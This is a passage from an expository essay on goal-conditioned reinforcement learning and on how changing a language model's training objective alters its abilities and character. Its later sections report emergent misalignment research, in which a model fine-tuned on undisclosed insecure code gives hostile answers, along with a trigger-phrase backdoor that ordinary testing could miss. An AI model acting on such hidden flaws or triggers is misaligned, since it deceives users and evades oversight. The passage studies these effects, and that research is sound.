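In a better experiment, people who had not seen the training data would write the goals after training. Some goals would resemble the recordings, some would combine recorded behaviours in new ways, and some would be physically possible but unlike anything recorded. For each goal, researchers could compare four agents: the general one, a specialist trained on the same recordings, a planner with a model learned from those recordings, and the same planner with the true simulator.

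If the specialist succeeded where the general agent failed, the recordings must have contained enough information, and the general agent must have lost it or failed to use it. If both failed but the planner with the true simulator succeeded, the problem would probably be in the recordings. If that planner failed too, the researchers would have to check the planner and how they had stated the goal.

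Researchers could then repeat the comparison with larger representations, keeping the recordings and the network's design the same. If the gap between the general agent and the specialists closed for unfamiliar goals too, that would support the idea that goals can be swapped freely. If it closed only for goals like those the agent had practised, that would suggest that the training objective determines which goals a model can serve.

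## Asking a sequence model for a goal or a return

Successor features and forward-backward representations estimate how good each action would be for a new goal. Another family of methods skips this estimate and trains a network to predict what recorded agents did, given what each recording achieved. After training, the network stays fixed, and the designer supplies the outcome she wants as an input.

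### Rewards as commands

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposes a network that takes rewards as inputs instead of predicting them. It receives commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", and a command can also name a state to reach. The agent makes its training examples from its own past. If a robot collected 7 units of reward in the 30 steps after step 20, its action at step 20 becomes an example of how to get 7 units in 30 steps from that situation, even if the robot was trying to do something else. Every pair of steps provides an example, so a recording of 1,000 steps provides about half a million.

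*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It treats each recording as a sequence of states and actions, and labels each step with its *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it. To use the network, the designer picks a target return, say 10. If the first action brings a reward of 3, the target falls to 7 before the network predicts the next action.

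In one Decision Transformer example, the recordings are random walks on a network of points, and every step gives a reward of -1 until the walker reaches a certain point. When prompted with the highest return available, the model produced shortest paths, although none of the recordings came from an expert. On recordings of simulated walking robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, where 100 is an expert's score, and Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns the values of actions, averaged 63.9.

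The transformer itself may not matter much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that a much smaller network, given only the current state and the desired return, does about as well on most of these tasks.

### What the goal input accepts

A designer who requests a return can choose only the amount of a reward already labeled in the recordings. If the garden robot's recordings are labeled with apple counts, she can ask for eight apples or two. To ask for watered pots, she would have to relabel the recordings and retrain the network. *RvS* (2021) treats returns and goal states as two kinds of outcome that a network can take as input. Goal states allow more variety, but they specify only where the robot ends up.

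Within that range, the network should ideally act as a family of policies, one for each requested return, as *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tested, and matched almost perfectly in the game Pong. In another game, Seaquest, the network could achieve a higher return than the best recording when they asked for one.

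*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that people generally start by requesting a return above the theoretical maximum. This is risky because, as the economics survey points out, nothing in training determines how the network responds to a requested return far above any in its data.

To check whether the Decision Transformer merely copies the best recordings, Chen and colleagues also trained other networks to copy only the recordings with the highest returns. On a set of robot tasks, copying the top 10% scored 56.7 on average, and the Decision Transformer scored 56.1. For another test, they trained on 10,000 random recordings of a task where an agent must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a network that copied only successful recordings and 13.3% for CQL.

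Those results look like imitation. But in the game Breakout, with much less data, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while a network trained to copy the recordings never scored above 138.9, whatever share of them it used. The Decision Transformer's three runs varied widely, but it seems to have learned something useful from poor recordings too.

### Steering a diffusion model

The humanoid experiments included Diffuser, a planner built from a diffusion model. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing a little noise at a time. Diffuser generates whole trajectories this way, so its plans resemble the recordings it was trained on.

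A separate reward function can then steer the plan. After each round of noise removal, the planner shifts the plan slightly towards higher reward. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses this method to make robots walk in different ways. It also generates several candidate plans and keeps the one with the highest reward. In its simplest form, steering aims to sample a trajectory $\tau$ with a probability proportional to

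$$p_\theta(\tau)\,e^{\lambda R(\tau)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the trained model, $R$ is the total reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose 90% of the model's plans earn 2 and the other 10% earn 5. With $\lambda=1$, the planner produces the better kind about 69% of the time. If the designer then chooses a reward function that scores the plans the other way round, only $R$ changes.

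This comes much closer to swapping goals freely than a Decision Transformer does, since $R$ can be a reward that nobody considered during training. However, unless the steering is very strong, the planner will rarely produce a plan that has almost no probability under the model. The designer may also have to train another model for each goal. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) describes steering Diffuser with a second model trained to predict a trajectory's total reward.

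### Asking for luck

Suppose action A pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 5. On average, A pays 1. If the recordings contain both actions equally often, a return-conditioned model behaves as follows:

| Requested return | Choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1 |
| 5 | B | 5 |
| 0 | A | 1 |

The model chooses A when asked for 10 because every recording with a return of 10 used A. The method treats luck as something the agent can choose. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. With unlimited data, a model asked for return $g$ in state $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

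$$\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is how often the recorded agents took the action. For A and a return of 10, this is $0.5\times0.1/0.05=1$.

The recordings contain all the information needed to choose well. A planner that learned the odds from them would calculate an average return of 1 for A and 5 for B. The return-conditioned model instead predicts what the recorded agents had usually done when they ended up with 10.

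Steering a diffusion model can cause the same problem if the model generates outcomes along with actions. The steering formula gives the lucky version of A a weight of $0.1e^{10\lambda}$, the unlucky version a weight of 0.9, and B a weight of $e^{5\lambda}$. The planner is more likely to choose A than B once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.44, and at $\lambda=1$ it chooses A 94% of the time.

In this example, the designer could avoid the problem by asking for 5, if she knew to do so. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no request works. Suppose a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one does so with probability 0.1, and both otherwise give 0. The recorded agents chose the good action only 10% of the time. Of all the recordings, $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ show the good action with a return of 1, and $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ show the bad action with a return of 1, so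 a model asked for 1 picks each action half the time. Its return averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 is even worse, and more recordings of the same kind would not help.

### When a request is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that requesting a return works under three conditions, for tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recordings achieve the requested return.
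2. The environment is nearly deterministic, so at each step the result of an action differs from its usual result with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The request falls by the amount of each reward received.

The agent's average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac1\alpha+2\right)H^2$$

For a task of ten steps with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the shortfall is at most 0.12, out of a possible return of 10. For actions A and B, with the payoffs divided by 10 to fit the theorem, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The bound is then 2.2, which guarantees nothing because returns range from 0 to 1.

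In a deterministic environment, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the shortfall disappears, as long as some recordings achieve the requested return. But finding such recordings can take an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the model makes the right first choice only when asked for a return that at most one recording in $10^{H/2}$ achieves. With $H = 20$ steps, that is one in ten billion. Methods that learn the value of each step avoid this requirement because they need examples of the useful steps, but not of a whole successful run.

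They also tested this in a simulation where a point moves around a plane. The reward is 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. The recordings are random walks, and any walk that reaches the goal will probably spend longer in the ring, so few if any have a positive total. Neither return-conditioned method they tested learned to earn a positive return. Both did well when the reward instead rose smoothly towards the goal, though implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method, still did better.

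### Conditioning on what the agent controls

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves a condition for when such a model can reliably achieve a goal that appears in its data. The condition is that knowing a recording achieved the goal doesn't change the odds of what the environment did at any step. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because A always gives its reward in the recordings that achieve that return.

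Their method, ESPER, therefore replaces each recording's return with an average that doesn't depend on luck. One network sorts the recordings into clusters, and another uses the cluster to help predict the environment's next state. Training penalises the first network if the cluster improves this prediction, but rewards it if the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions. ESPER then labels each recording with its cluster's average return and trains a return-conditioned model on these labels.

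In the example, recordings of A would ideally form one cluster, with an average of 1, and recordings of B another, with an average of 5. No recording is labelled 10 any more, so the highest request the data support is 5, and requesting 5 leads to B.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, the game Connect Four against an opponent who plays partly at random, and the puzzle game 2048. The best possible average is 1 on each task:

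| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER removes the effect of luck by estimating the average return for each kind of behaviour. This average is close to the value estimate that upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to avoid. ESPER's labels still describe behaviour in the recordings, so the method doesn't by itself provide examples of better behaviour.

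### Repeated training

An agent can also follow commands, relabel the results, train on them and repeat. Schmidhuber introduced this version for deterministic environments, but other researchers used it more widely. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that this method can fail to reach the best policy when outcomes depend partly on chance, and can even make a perfect policy worse.

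In their example, an agent has two actions and two possible goals, which its commands name equally often. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy is to take the action that matches the command, which succeeds 60% of the time. Now let an agent with this policy train on its own results. Of the attempts that ended at the first goal, 60% used the first action, and the other 40% used the second action and got there by accident. The new policy copies these proportions, so its success rate is only

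$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

More training doesn't repair the damage. The relabelling discards what the agent was trying to do and counts every accident as a good example.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, find that the method is more reliable when chance plays little part. They prove that repeated training reaches the best policy in deterministic environments, and that any finite number of rounds gives nearly optimal results in environments close enough to deterministic. In some other environments, a tiny change in the environment's probabilities can greatly change how often the agent succeeds.

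The proofs show near-optimality under endless training only in two special cases, unless the agent also keeps choosing some actions at random. They cover finite environments and don't account for errors from real networks and limited data, so they don't guarantee that a large trained model would be equally stable.

### Combining pieces of different recordings

Even when nothing in the environment is random, these models have trouble with goals that require combining parts of several recordings. Suppose a robot has recordings of trips from the hall to the kitchen and from the kitchen to the garden, but none from the hall to the garden. A planner with a world model can easily join the two trips. But a goal-conditioned model usually trains on goals taken from later in the same recording, as *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) explains,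 so its training data has no example of what to do in the hall when the goal is the garden.

Researchers call joining such pieces *stitching*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the inability to do it as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Value-based methods can stitch because they pass values back from each step to the one before it. Once the robot learns that the kitchen is a good place to reach the garden from, it also learns to value going from the hall to the kitchen. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) adds that these methods can train on goals drawn from other recordings.

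Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of recordings. In the easier set, every recording from the starting area headed towards places from which other recordings led to the goal. A model that received only the current state did almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it also received the history, and every history from the start continued past the turning that led to the goal. The harder set added recordings that went in the wrong direction from the start, and the simpler model then failed too. It had succeeded on the easier set by following the usual behaviour, without really responding to the request.

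Later work finds similar failures. In *QHyer* (2026), a Decision Transformer does not reach the goal in a maze test, while IQL reaches it by combining segments from different recordings.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main benchmark for this kind of learning, with 85 sets of recordings from eight types of environment. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) uses two kinds of data from it. One contains complete demonstrations for every pair of start and goal in the test, and the other requires stitching. A method that does well on the first and badly on the second is probably relying on complete demonstrations.

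Some methods add value estimates to the sequence model. QHyer gives its model an estimate of an action's value instead of a recorded return. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) has the model estimate the probability of reaching a goal and try to maximise it. As with ESPER, the improvement comes from giving the model some of what a value-based agent would compute.

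Scale might be another solution. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, show that methods can stitch even when they learn from the results of whole runs instead of passing values from step to step. They suggest that larger networks might stitch without special algorithms. If so, large Decision Transformers may not share the failures of small ones. But a network that learns from whole runs can still estimate values, so the finding may not apply to a network that only predicts recorded actions.

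### Testing for a usable goal slot

A model with a usable goal slot should respond to what an action achieves, and not to how often someone took it. Researchers could test this by changing the recorded agents' habits while keeping the environment the same. In the example where the good action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, an ideal return-conditioned model asked for 1 would choose as follows:

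| Share of recordings with the good action | Model chooses the good action |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |

A planner with enough recordings to learn the odds would always choose the good action in all three cases. If a trained sequence model matched the table, its goal input would mainly select from behaviour already in the recordings.

A second test would remove every recording that connects certain starts to certain goals, but keep recordings of each part of those trips. Researchers would then ask the model for the missing trips and compare its results with those of a model that copies the most similar recording and a planner that has the true simulator. The data would also need misleading recordings, as in the harder set, so that the model couldn't succeed just by following common behaviour. If larger sequence models approached the planner's success rate on these trips,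 that would be strong evidence that they use the goal to work out what to do.

Some test goals should also combine familiar things in new ways, such as a known object in a known room where no recording shows it. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that there was no known benchmark designed for such combinations.

Passing these tests would show that a model can pursue new goals of a kind its input already accepts. To test interchange more fully, researchers would have to supply a reward function that nobody used to label the recordings. A steered diffusion model is the better candidate because it can accept such a function directly. The environment should include some chance, because a planner that bases its plans on lucky outcomes could otherwise pass.

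## What changes when a language model's objective is changed

A pretrained language model is the closest existing example of a broad predictor that is given its objective afterwards. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text, then train it further for other purposes, such as solving problems correctly or being helpful. AIXI also starts with a general predictor and learns its task later, from rewards.

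Unlike AIXI, a language model has no separate planner that uses the predictor without altering it. It also has no separate component that specifies its goal, because the parameters that predict how a text continues also determine what the model writes. A user can state a goal in the prompt, but developers usually give the model a lasting objective by changing its parameters, which also changes the predictor. How this affects the *interchange* claim depends on whether the new objective creates abilities or selects among existing ones. For *retrofit*, it matters whether developers can change one kind of behaviour without changing the rest.

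### One attempt and many attempts

Most of the evidence about abilities comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If the reward-is-enough hypothesis is right, this training might produce new abilities.

Researchers test this by giving the original model, called the base model, many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

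$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on average once in fifty attempts looks almost useless when given a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Training that makes this model reliable has mostly selected an ability the model already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition-style maths problems. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved as training went on:

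| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became much better at solving problems on a single attempt, but it could solve fewer problems when given many attempts. For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training makes it always solve one and never the other. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 2% to 50%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

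Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and in Llama 3.1 8B, and on coding and visual problems as well as maths. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, one trained model solved 19 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. For the two AIME problems the researchers checked, the trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to write. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are bounded by it.

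Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the trained model's output as random as the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model instead raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with enough attempts can get a numerical answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that high scores over many attempts can therefore be misleading and proposes counting only problems that a model solves in a minimum share of its attempts.

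Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their solutions. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement.

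Yue and colleagues had anticipated that some correct answers might be lucky, so they read some solutions themselves. They could judge only six of the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and it had at least one valid solution for five of them. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, but they relied mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, which they ran several times on each solution. They verified some of its judgements by hand.

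Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers makes correct reasoning more likely, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But this is compatible with the view that training selects among the kinds of reasoning a model already produces, since training can't reinforce correct reasoning that the model never produces.

Lucky guesses are less of a problem in tasks that require a series of actions. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three tests of using software tools, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. With 128 attempts per task, the share of WebShop tasks that Gemma 4 31B always completed rose from 0% in the base version to 26% in the finished version, but the share it never completed rose from 12% to 44%.

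In 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test, the finished version gained less from extra attempts than the base model did, relative to how often each failed on a single attempt. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers have not fully disclosed how they trained the finished versions. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a simple prompt and more lenient rules for calling tools, which on average roughly tripled their single-attempt score on one of the tests. They turned off the finished models' extended reasoning where they could. Their results show that base models can do much more in such tasks than their first attempts suggest, but the size of the gap depends partly on the set-up.

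### Sharpening a model without rewards

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's most likely solutions more likely, the same improvement should be possible without rewards. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tries this by drawing solutions from the base model with probabilities proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $\alpha=4$, two solutions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would instead have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16. The paper reports that this method's single-attempt performance matches that of reinforcement learning, and sometimes beats it.

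Later tests are less favourable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the method raised three base models' scores on a standard set of maths problems by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points, but the versions trained by reinforcement learning still scored about 8 to 12 points higher. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the method beats making the model's output less random only when the base model suits the task reasonably well.

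Reinforcement learning can turn a rare correct solution into the usual one because it favours whatever the checker accepts, whereas raising the model's probabilities to a power favours answers that were already likely, right or wrong. The remaining gap between the two methods therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates abilities.

### When a rare solution disappears

A common training method, GRPO, scores each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the score is

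$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the mean. The scores are then 0 (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92.3% of the time (Zhou, 2026, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*). Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters, which can make the rare solution even less likely before it is ever rewarded.

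Zhou tested a remedy for the loss in coverage on Qwen2.5-7B. For problems the base model failed in all eight attempts, training only penalised the model for drifting from the base model's behaviour. Across three training runs, this improved results on both single and repeated attempts compared with ordinary GRPO, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

### When training adds an ability

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from small models whose training data the researchers control completely. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models of 100 million parameters on word problems that required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of this length, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but never more likely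 to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, enabled the models to solve harder problems that they previously could not solve even with 128 attempts. Training on problems that were much too hard did not produce these gains.

Another experiment tested whether a skill would transfer to problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning produced this transfer when simple examples from the new context made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

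Combining known skills seems to work in a similar way. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$, which the earlier training had deliberately left out. In Qu's own experiments, some small models could carry out every step reliably but failed to learn the combination, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. They began to learn it after seeing a modest number of worked examples of combinations.

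*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise finds that models learn to combine skills in new ways through reinforcement learning only if they already have the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on tasks that combine them. Training on the combined tasks improved performance on those tasks substantially and mostly preserved or improved the separate skills.

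Training a model to use wholly new strategies is harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on familiar kinds of maths problem, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a different approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more hopeful results on programming tasks, where models made almost no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that training can teach behaviour the base model almost never produces if the rewards are correct and frequent enough to guide the model towards it.

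Developers can also supply the missing solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated reinforcement learning with training on a few worked solutions from a teacher, 20 problems at a time. Across five models, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times, models trained this way solved 226. But unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 that their base models had solved. Because the method uses a teacher, its gains don't show what reward alone can create.

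Training a language model on a new objective mostly selects among its existing abilities, though it can add new ones if the model already has the component skills and sometimes succeeds at the task. This gives some support to the idea that goals can be swapped freely, since one base model can be the starting point for many objectives. But like AIXI's prior, the base model is only a starting point. Training for each objective produces a different modified copy, and a copy trained for one objective may have lost solutions that another would need.

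### Insecure code and unrelated questions

An engineer who wants to give a trained model a new goal needs to change the goal and keep everything else the same. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a case where this failed, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw that the reply doesn't mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight questions chosen to reveal the effect, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

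In control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the hostility apparently depended on the assistant seeming to deceive the user. Another model was trained on examples that contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and seldom otherwise, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the change.

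Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, and in models as small as half a billion parameters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, find that the effect is broad but much stronger on some questions than others. They could partly predict which questions would be more affected from the model's internal activity on them before the narrow training. They also varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the broader effect, but found no run that clearly did.

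### Characters in the pretraining text

One proposed explanation is that a language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of character, and that narrow training changes how likely it is to imitate each one. For example, suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its replies come from a helpful character rather than a malicious one, and that the malicious character is ten times as likely to hide a security flaw. After three examples of hidden flaws the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the malicious character. The model would then predict malicious answers to every question. But if the user has asked for flawed code to use in a class, both characters are equally likely to provide it, so the odds don't change.

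Training a network is not the same as updating odds, and a model that had switched characters completely would give hostile answers far more than 20% of the time. Still, OpenAI researchers found evidence for this explanation in 2025. They identified a pattern of internal activity that was associated with morally dubious characters and was stronger in the misaligned models. Artificially strengthening this pattern increased the misalignment, and weakening it reduced the misalignment.

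A rival explanation is that the spread comes from the training method and has little to do with character. Training may change the model's activity in roughly the same way on every prompt because that is easier than changing it on only a few. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the changes on training questions and on unrelated questions overlapped considerably, but both explanations predict this.

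### Small changes to a model

Other findings make retrofitting look easier. *Persona vectors* are steering vectors, or directions in a model's internal activity, for traits such as flattery or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can find one from just a description of the trait. While the model is running, they can add a multiple of the vector $v$ to its activity $h$, which gives

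$$h+\alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses it, without retraining the model. Researchers can also combine several vectors or use them to monitor whether a trait is growing.

An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original ones fixed. The smallest kind changes a table of parameters by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 new numbers instead of 25 million. Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single adapter of this kind. The change also takes little training to reverse. The OpenAI researchers restored normal behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples.

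Changing a language model's objective can leave its scores on general tests mostly intact, but it can also lower them. Anthropic's paper "Persona Vectors" studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. It found that steering a model strongly with these vectors while it was running lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding a trait's vector during training, which reduced the pressure on the model to develop that trait itself, lowered the score less.

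Steady test scores don't rule out side effects from a changed objective, because most such tests give a model only one attempt at each question. Yue and colleagues showed that a model can improve on that measure while losing solutions it could once have found. A fair test would also compare the model before and after the change over many attempts.

### What this means for retrofit

If a few thousand parameters can change a model's character while leaving its knowledge intact, then knowledge and character are to some extent separate, which favours retrofit. But a small change to the parameters can have very large effects on behaviour. The adapter that made a model give bad medical advice also changed its answers to questions unrelated to medicine. An engineer may be able to change a model's character easily without being able to change only one of its aims.

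The spread to other behavior suggests that the model stores its aims together with its concepts of kinds of people. If so, replacing an aim would also change other traits that the model associates with the kind of person who has that aim. But most of the evidence comes from answers to questions, so it doesn't establish that these models would pursue hostile goals through a long series of actions.

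An experiment with small models could separate the two explanations, using controlled pretraining data as Zhang, Neubig and Yue did. Researchers would write three collections of stories that contain the same facts about the world. In the first, characters who hide flaws in their work also tend to be cruel. In the second, they tend to be kind, and in the third, hiding flaws is unrelated to either trait. The researchers would pretrain one model on each collection, train all three models in the same way to hide flaws, and then test how the models treat people.

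If goals are stored with concepts of character, the first model should become crueller, the second kinder, and the third neither. If the training method causes the spread, all three should change in much the same way.

The researchers could then try to make the first model hide flaws without becoming crueller by penalising any change in its other behaviour, much as Zhou's method does for maths problems. If a small adapter could do this, and the model kept its abilities over many attempts and in tasks with many steps, engineers could separate aims that pretraining had joined. If every successful adapter had to be much larger, or made the model lose other abilities, retrofit would fail for that goal, even though changing the model's whole character was easy.
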